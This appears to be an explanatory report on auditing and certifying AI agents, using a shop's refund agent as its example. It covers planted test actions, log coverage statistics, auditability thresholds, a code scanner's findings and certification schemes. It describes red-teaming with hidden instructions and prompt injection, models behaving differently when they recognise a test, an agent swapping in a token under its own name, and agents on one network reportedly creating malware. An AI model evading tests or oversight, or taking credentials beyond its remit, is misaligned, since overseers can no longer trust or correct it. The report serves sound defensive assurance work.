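A script can't show how the model behaves, so the testers put the model back and give it difficult tickets. Mallah recommends hiding instructions in each data source the agent reads, giving it contradictory orders from different people, and testing it while some systems are failing. At the shop, the tests could include a repair guide with hidden instructions, a customer who contradicts Ana, and a refund service that pays without confirming.

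Mallah also warns that models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, and regards results that don't control for this as invalid. This is a serious objection to tests of the agent's conduct, but it matters less for the planted actions, because no model takes part and the harness runs the same logging code as usual. The shop could check the agent's conduct in normal operation by occasionally sending test tickets through the live system from customer accounts it owns.

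Removing the approved amount from every entry should make the approval rule undecidable, as in the earlier example. If the program still returns "comply", it is treating missing evidence as compliance. Removing the data class should not change any verdict, because none of the three rules uses it. The shop can then consider whether it has another reason to keep that field.

For the drill, the testers give an employee who did not plan it only a customer's complaint that a stranger has phoned. They time how long the employee takes to find the email to B, apply the rules and name the person who authorised the run, then check the answers against what they planted. A second drill on a 100-day-old case would show what the employee can still establish after the shop has deleted the ticket text.

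The time an investigation takes does not include audit detection latency, Nian and colleagues' term for the delay between a violation and the moment the log contains enough information to show that it happened. If the harness delivers its log once a night, this delay can be almost a day, even if the employee then needs only ten minutes to investigate.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs a certification scheme for agents. Its July 2026 filing, *Response to Consultation*, lists events that should trigger a new assessment, including a new model version, incidents, near misses, and changes to prompts, tools, permissions, approval limits or logging. The log tests should be repeated even when only the model changes, because a new model might send several tool calls at once where the old one sent one.

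### What 300 planted actions can show

Suppose the testers plant 300 actions and find all of them in the log. If the harness misses each action with probability m, the chance of this result is (1 − m) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - m)^300 = 0.05
m = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994
```

The test therefore supports a miss rate of at most about 1%, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the testers had failed to find one action, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

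A miss rate of 1% sounds low, but a long run gives the harness many chances to miss something. If it logs each action with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of a complete log for a 20-action run is:

```
0.99^20 ≈ 0.818
```

Nearly one run in five would then lack at least one entry, compared with about one in seventeen for the six-step refund run.

| Planted actions, all found | Upper bound on the miss rate | 20-action runs with a complete log, at that bound |
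|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 82% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 98% |

Both calculations assume that the harness misses actions independently and with the same probability each time. The bound also assumes that the planted actions resemble the live ones. Real faults often come in clusters. If the 300 actions came from 50 runs of six steps, and the usual fault were a crash that loses a whole run's log, the shop would have tested only 50 independent cases, and the upper bound would be about 6%. Clustering improves the result of the second calculation. If the harness lost the whole log for 1% of runs and logged the rest perfectly, 99% of runs would have a complete log.

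### Failures that a random sample misses

Suppose one live action in a thousand is a manager overriding a refusal, and the harness never logs these overrides. A random sample of 300 actions would contain no overrides about 74% of the time, so the test would probably find no missing entries. The conclusion that the harness misses at most 1% of actions would be correct, but the log would still omit every override, the entries an auditor might need most.

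Testers can reduce this problem by planting a set number of actions of each type. This requires more actions, since a bound of 1% for each of ten types takes 3,000. It also covers only the types that somebody has thought of.

The calculation doesn't hold for attackers, because they don't choose actions at random. If one route to the refund service bypasses the log, an attacker who finds it can use it every time, however rare it is in ordinary work. Likewise, an agent that resists 300 doctored tickets in a test of conduct may fail on the next one if the attacker has found a new technique. The shop therefore needs testers who search for weak points, and it needs to keep comparing live logs with independent records after the test ends.

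### Auditability as a set of thresholds

Nian and colleagues formally define a run as auditable, with respect to a set of rules and a log, if seven measures meet thresholds the operator has chosen for the deployment. Six must reach a minimum, and the seventh, gap burden, must stay below a maximum.

Suppose the shop sets strict thresholds and repeats the earlier case in which the payments agent replaced an expired token with one in its own name:

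| Measure | Shop's threshold | Result of the test run |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | At least 1 | 1 |
| Record fidelity | At least 1 | 1 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | At least 1 | 1 |
| Gap burden | At most 0 steps | 0 steps |
| Decidability rate | At least 1 | 1 |
| Attribution completeness | At least 1 | 0.83 |
| Integrity level | At least 2 | 3 |

The run is not auditable, because a good score on one measure can't make up for a failure on another. The same run would pass if the shop lowered its attribution threshold to 0.8, so payments need their own threshold of 1.

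Nian and colleagues expect suitable thresholds to depend on each deployment's risks, regulations and rules. The definition applies to a single run, so the shop would have to add its own figure to describe a whole deployment, such as the share of test runs that pass.

Improving a log on one measure can also lower its score on another. With a fidelity threshold of 0.50, the shallow log in the earlier example would pass, but the version extended to all six steps would fail.

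### An Auditability Card for the refund agent

Nian and colleagues also propose an Auditability Card, a short form with six questions that the supplier or operator of an agent system answers in public. Five cover the parts of an audit verdict, and the sixth asks what happens when logs are missing. If the shop adopted the measures from the earlier sections, its card might read:

| Question | Answer for the refund agent |
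|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Ticket reads, opened customer records, refund requests, approval requests and emails, with arguments, results and outcomes |
| Which phases does it cover? | Refusals, approvals, retries and handovers, each as a separate entry |
| Which rules can a program check? | The approval, address and ticket rules, but not whether an email contains more than it should |
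| What responsibility chain is available? | The agent, the employee who assigned the ticket and the manager who approved the refund. Automatic night runs name only a sponsor |
| What protects the log? | A signed hash chain, with the latest hash and entry count sent to an outside witness every hour |
| What if the log is missing? | The refund, approval, customer and mail systems keep their own records. The ticket text is lost after 90 days |

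The card makes weaknesses easier to see. In Nian and colleagues' example card for Aegis, the answer to the last question is that the tool has no built-in recovery. But the card doesn't include evidence for its answers, so an operator can describe a log that the harness doesn't reliably write. The shop could attach its test results to each answer, such as the number of planted actions and how many the testers found.

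### The 617 findings in six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues argue that most public agent software is not ready for audits. They cite 617 security findings from a scan of OpenHands, SWE-agent, CodeAct, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and Generative Agents. The scanner rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tool functions that accept input from the model without checking it.

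The scanner described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reads code and configuration files without running them and looks for dangerous patterns, such as text from a model reaching a function that executes commands. It merges duplicate findings and gives each one a confidence score. A pattern inside a tool function starts at 0.90, and one in ordinary code starts at 0.55. Signs that the code checks its input lower the score, and the scanner suppresses findings that score below 0.30.

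A finding therefore marks suspicious code, not a demonstrated attack. On a benchmark that the researchers built themselves, Agent Audit found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised 6 false alarms. But on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it produced 680 raw findings, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its plugins. The share may be different for the six projects, but a raw count of findings can far exceed the number of actual defects.

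Even if all 617 findings were real, they would measure prerequisites for auditability, not auditability itself. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with unchecked tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records, and that a system whose agents don't authenticate each other cannot support attribution. This is plausible, but the scanner doesn't examine logs, so the number of findings in a project doesn't show how much of its activity is recorded. They call the result a lower bound on the problem, which is too strong because the count may include false alarms.

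Agent Audit may be more useful to an operator than its total suggests. It scanned 22,000 lines of code in under a second, so the shop could run it before every release. It might find a forgotten key for account 42 in a configuration file, or a Model Context Protocol server with access to far more files than it needs.

### Who should run the tests

The shop can test its own deployment, since it knows its rules and has access to all its systems, but the people who built the agent want it to pass. Mallah considers self-assessment insufficient and wants people without a commercial interest in the deployment to identify the risks. The harness supplier can test its logging code once for all its customers, but it doesn't know the shop's 200-euro limit and also has reasons to report success. An outside auditor is more independent, though the shop usually pays the auditor and decides what the auditor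 may see.

Under AIUC's proposal for financial institutions, the team that owns the agent tests it first, a separate function challenges the results, and internal audit checks whether the controls work. Outside assessors would come in when the company lacks the skill, independence or access to do this itself, or when the agent has a lot of authority. AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assessors or methods could create "correlated false confidence".

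A small firm may not have three separate teams. Wallsten and Lam point out that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms and that certification can become a barrier to entry. A small firm could still give the test some independence cheaply by having an outsider, such as its accountant, choose the planted actions and keep the list. The developers would then run the test without knowing which entries the outsider will look for.

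### What assurance schemes for agents examine

AIUC's scheme, AIUC-1, certifies particular agent systems. Accredited auditors check an organisation's controls, while AIUC runs technical tests and issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes one such audit, which covers policies, processes and operational controls. The assessment typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and companies with many agents usually start with the riskiest. AIUC's staff also help clients close gaps beforehand, so AIUC helps prepare the systems it tests and certifies.

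AIUC's filing uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The operator shows how it restricts tools, limits transactions and records tool calls. Testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and make decisions outside its task. The standard requires third-party tests of tool calls at least every three months. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a customer could not conclude from a certificate alone that a manager approves large refunds.

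The scheme appears to examine the log less closely than the agent's conduct. *Log model activity*, an April 2026 copy of the logging requirement on myctrl.tools, lists the typical evidence as a screenshot of logging code or settings, or example log entries. The auditor checks this evidence every 12 months. Protection against tampering is supplemental. AIUC's July release also lists a control for records of an agent's execution. Screenshots and example entries can show that the shop has set its harness to log refusals, but not that the harness logs every refusal. Planting actions and checking whether the log records them would test that directly.

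Certification is spreading quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that its public registry of assured providers would include AIUC-1. In August, KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for one of its own agent platforms after more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented answers and prompt injection. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the American accountants' institute has joined AIUC in offering a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. According to KPMG, the institute also plans to update the criteria for SOC 2, its widely used report on service companies' controls, to cover technologies such as AI.

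HITRUST, another certification body, specifies log content in more detail. It requires AI systems to log the model's exact input and output, the time, the user account, the origin of the request and the model version. The refusal of the 340-euro refund would appear in such a log, because the harness puts it into the next prompt. But the log could list the user account as "account 42", which would meet the requirement without identifying Ana.

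AIUC cautions that a certificate for a provider or model doesn't show that a customer has configured the agent properly. If the shop buys a certified support agent and connects it to a refund service with no limit, the certificate doesn't cover that connection. A buyer should ask which tools, permissions and versions the assessors tested.

### Certified parts and untested combinations

Mallah objects more broadly to certifying components, because several agents can each follow their rules and still cause harm together. A scheme that examines them one at a time may therefore certify a dangerous system. Mallah's example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents reportedly founded a "religion", hired people and created malware without being designed to.

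The sepsis experiment, where teams of agents did worse than single agents, is closer to a company's refund workflow than Moltbook, which has little in common with one. The shop's planned approval agent carries a similar risk, because it and the support agent could each pass a separate test and still together pay a refund that no person has considered.

Testing the whole workflow would reveal this, but it is expensive because someone has to maintain a copy of every connected system and invent new attacks. The results also go out of date quickly. If the shop changes a prompt or tool every two weeks, an assessment that takes four to eight weeks will describe a version that is no longer in use. Mallah sees the same problem in official guidelines, which may describe past systems by the time they take effect.

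AIUC responds by reassessing only the parts that a change affects, provided the operator can show that the rest is unaffected. This works for a new email template with fixed text but poorly for a new model, which can change how the agent uses every tool. In the cases Mallah's objection covers, interactions between agents make it hardest to show that the rest is unaffected.

Mallah would adjust the tests to an agent's autonomy, authority and possible impact, so a research assistant that only reads internal documents would need far less testing than agents that make payments. Much of the refund test takes little work to repeat once the test copy exists, because scripts plant the actions and a program checks the rules. The shop could run that part after every change and save the drills and new attacks for larger changes. Before the shop switches on the approval agent, it should add a case in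 which the support agent requests a 340-euro refund and no person responds, and check that the refund service refuses to pay.
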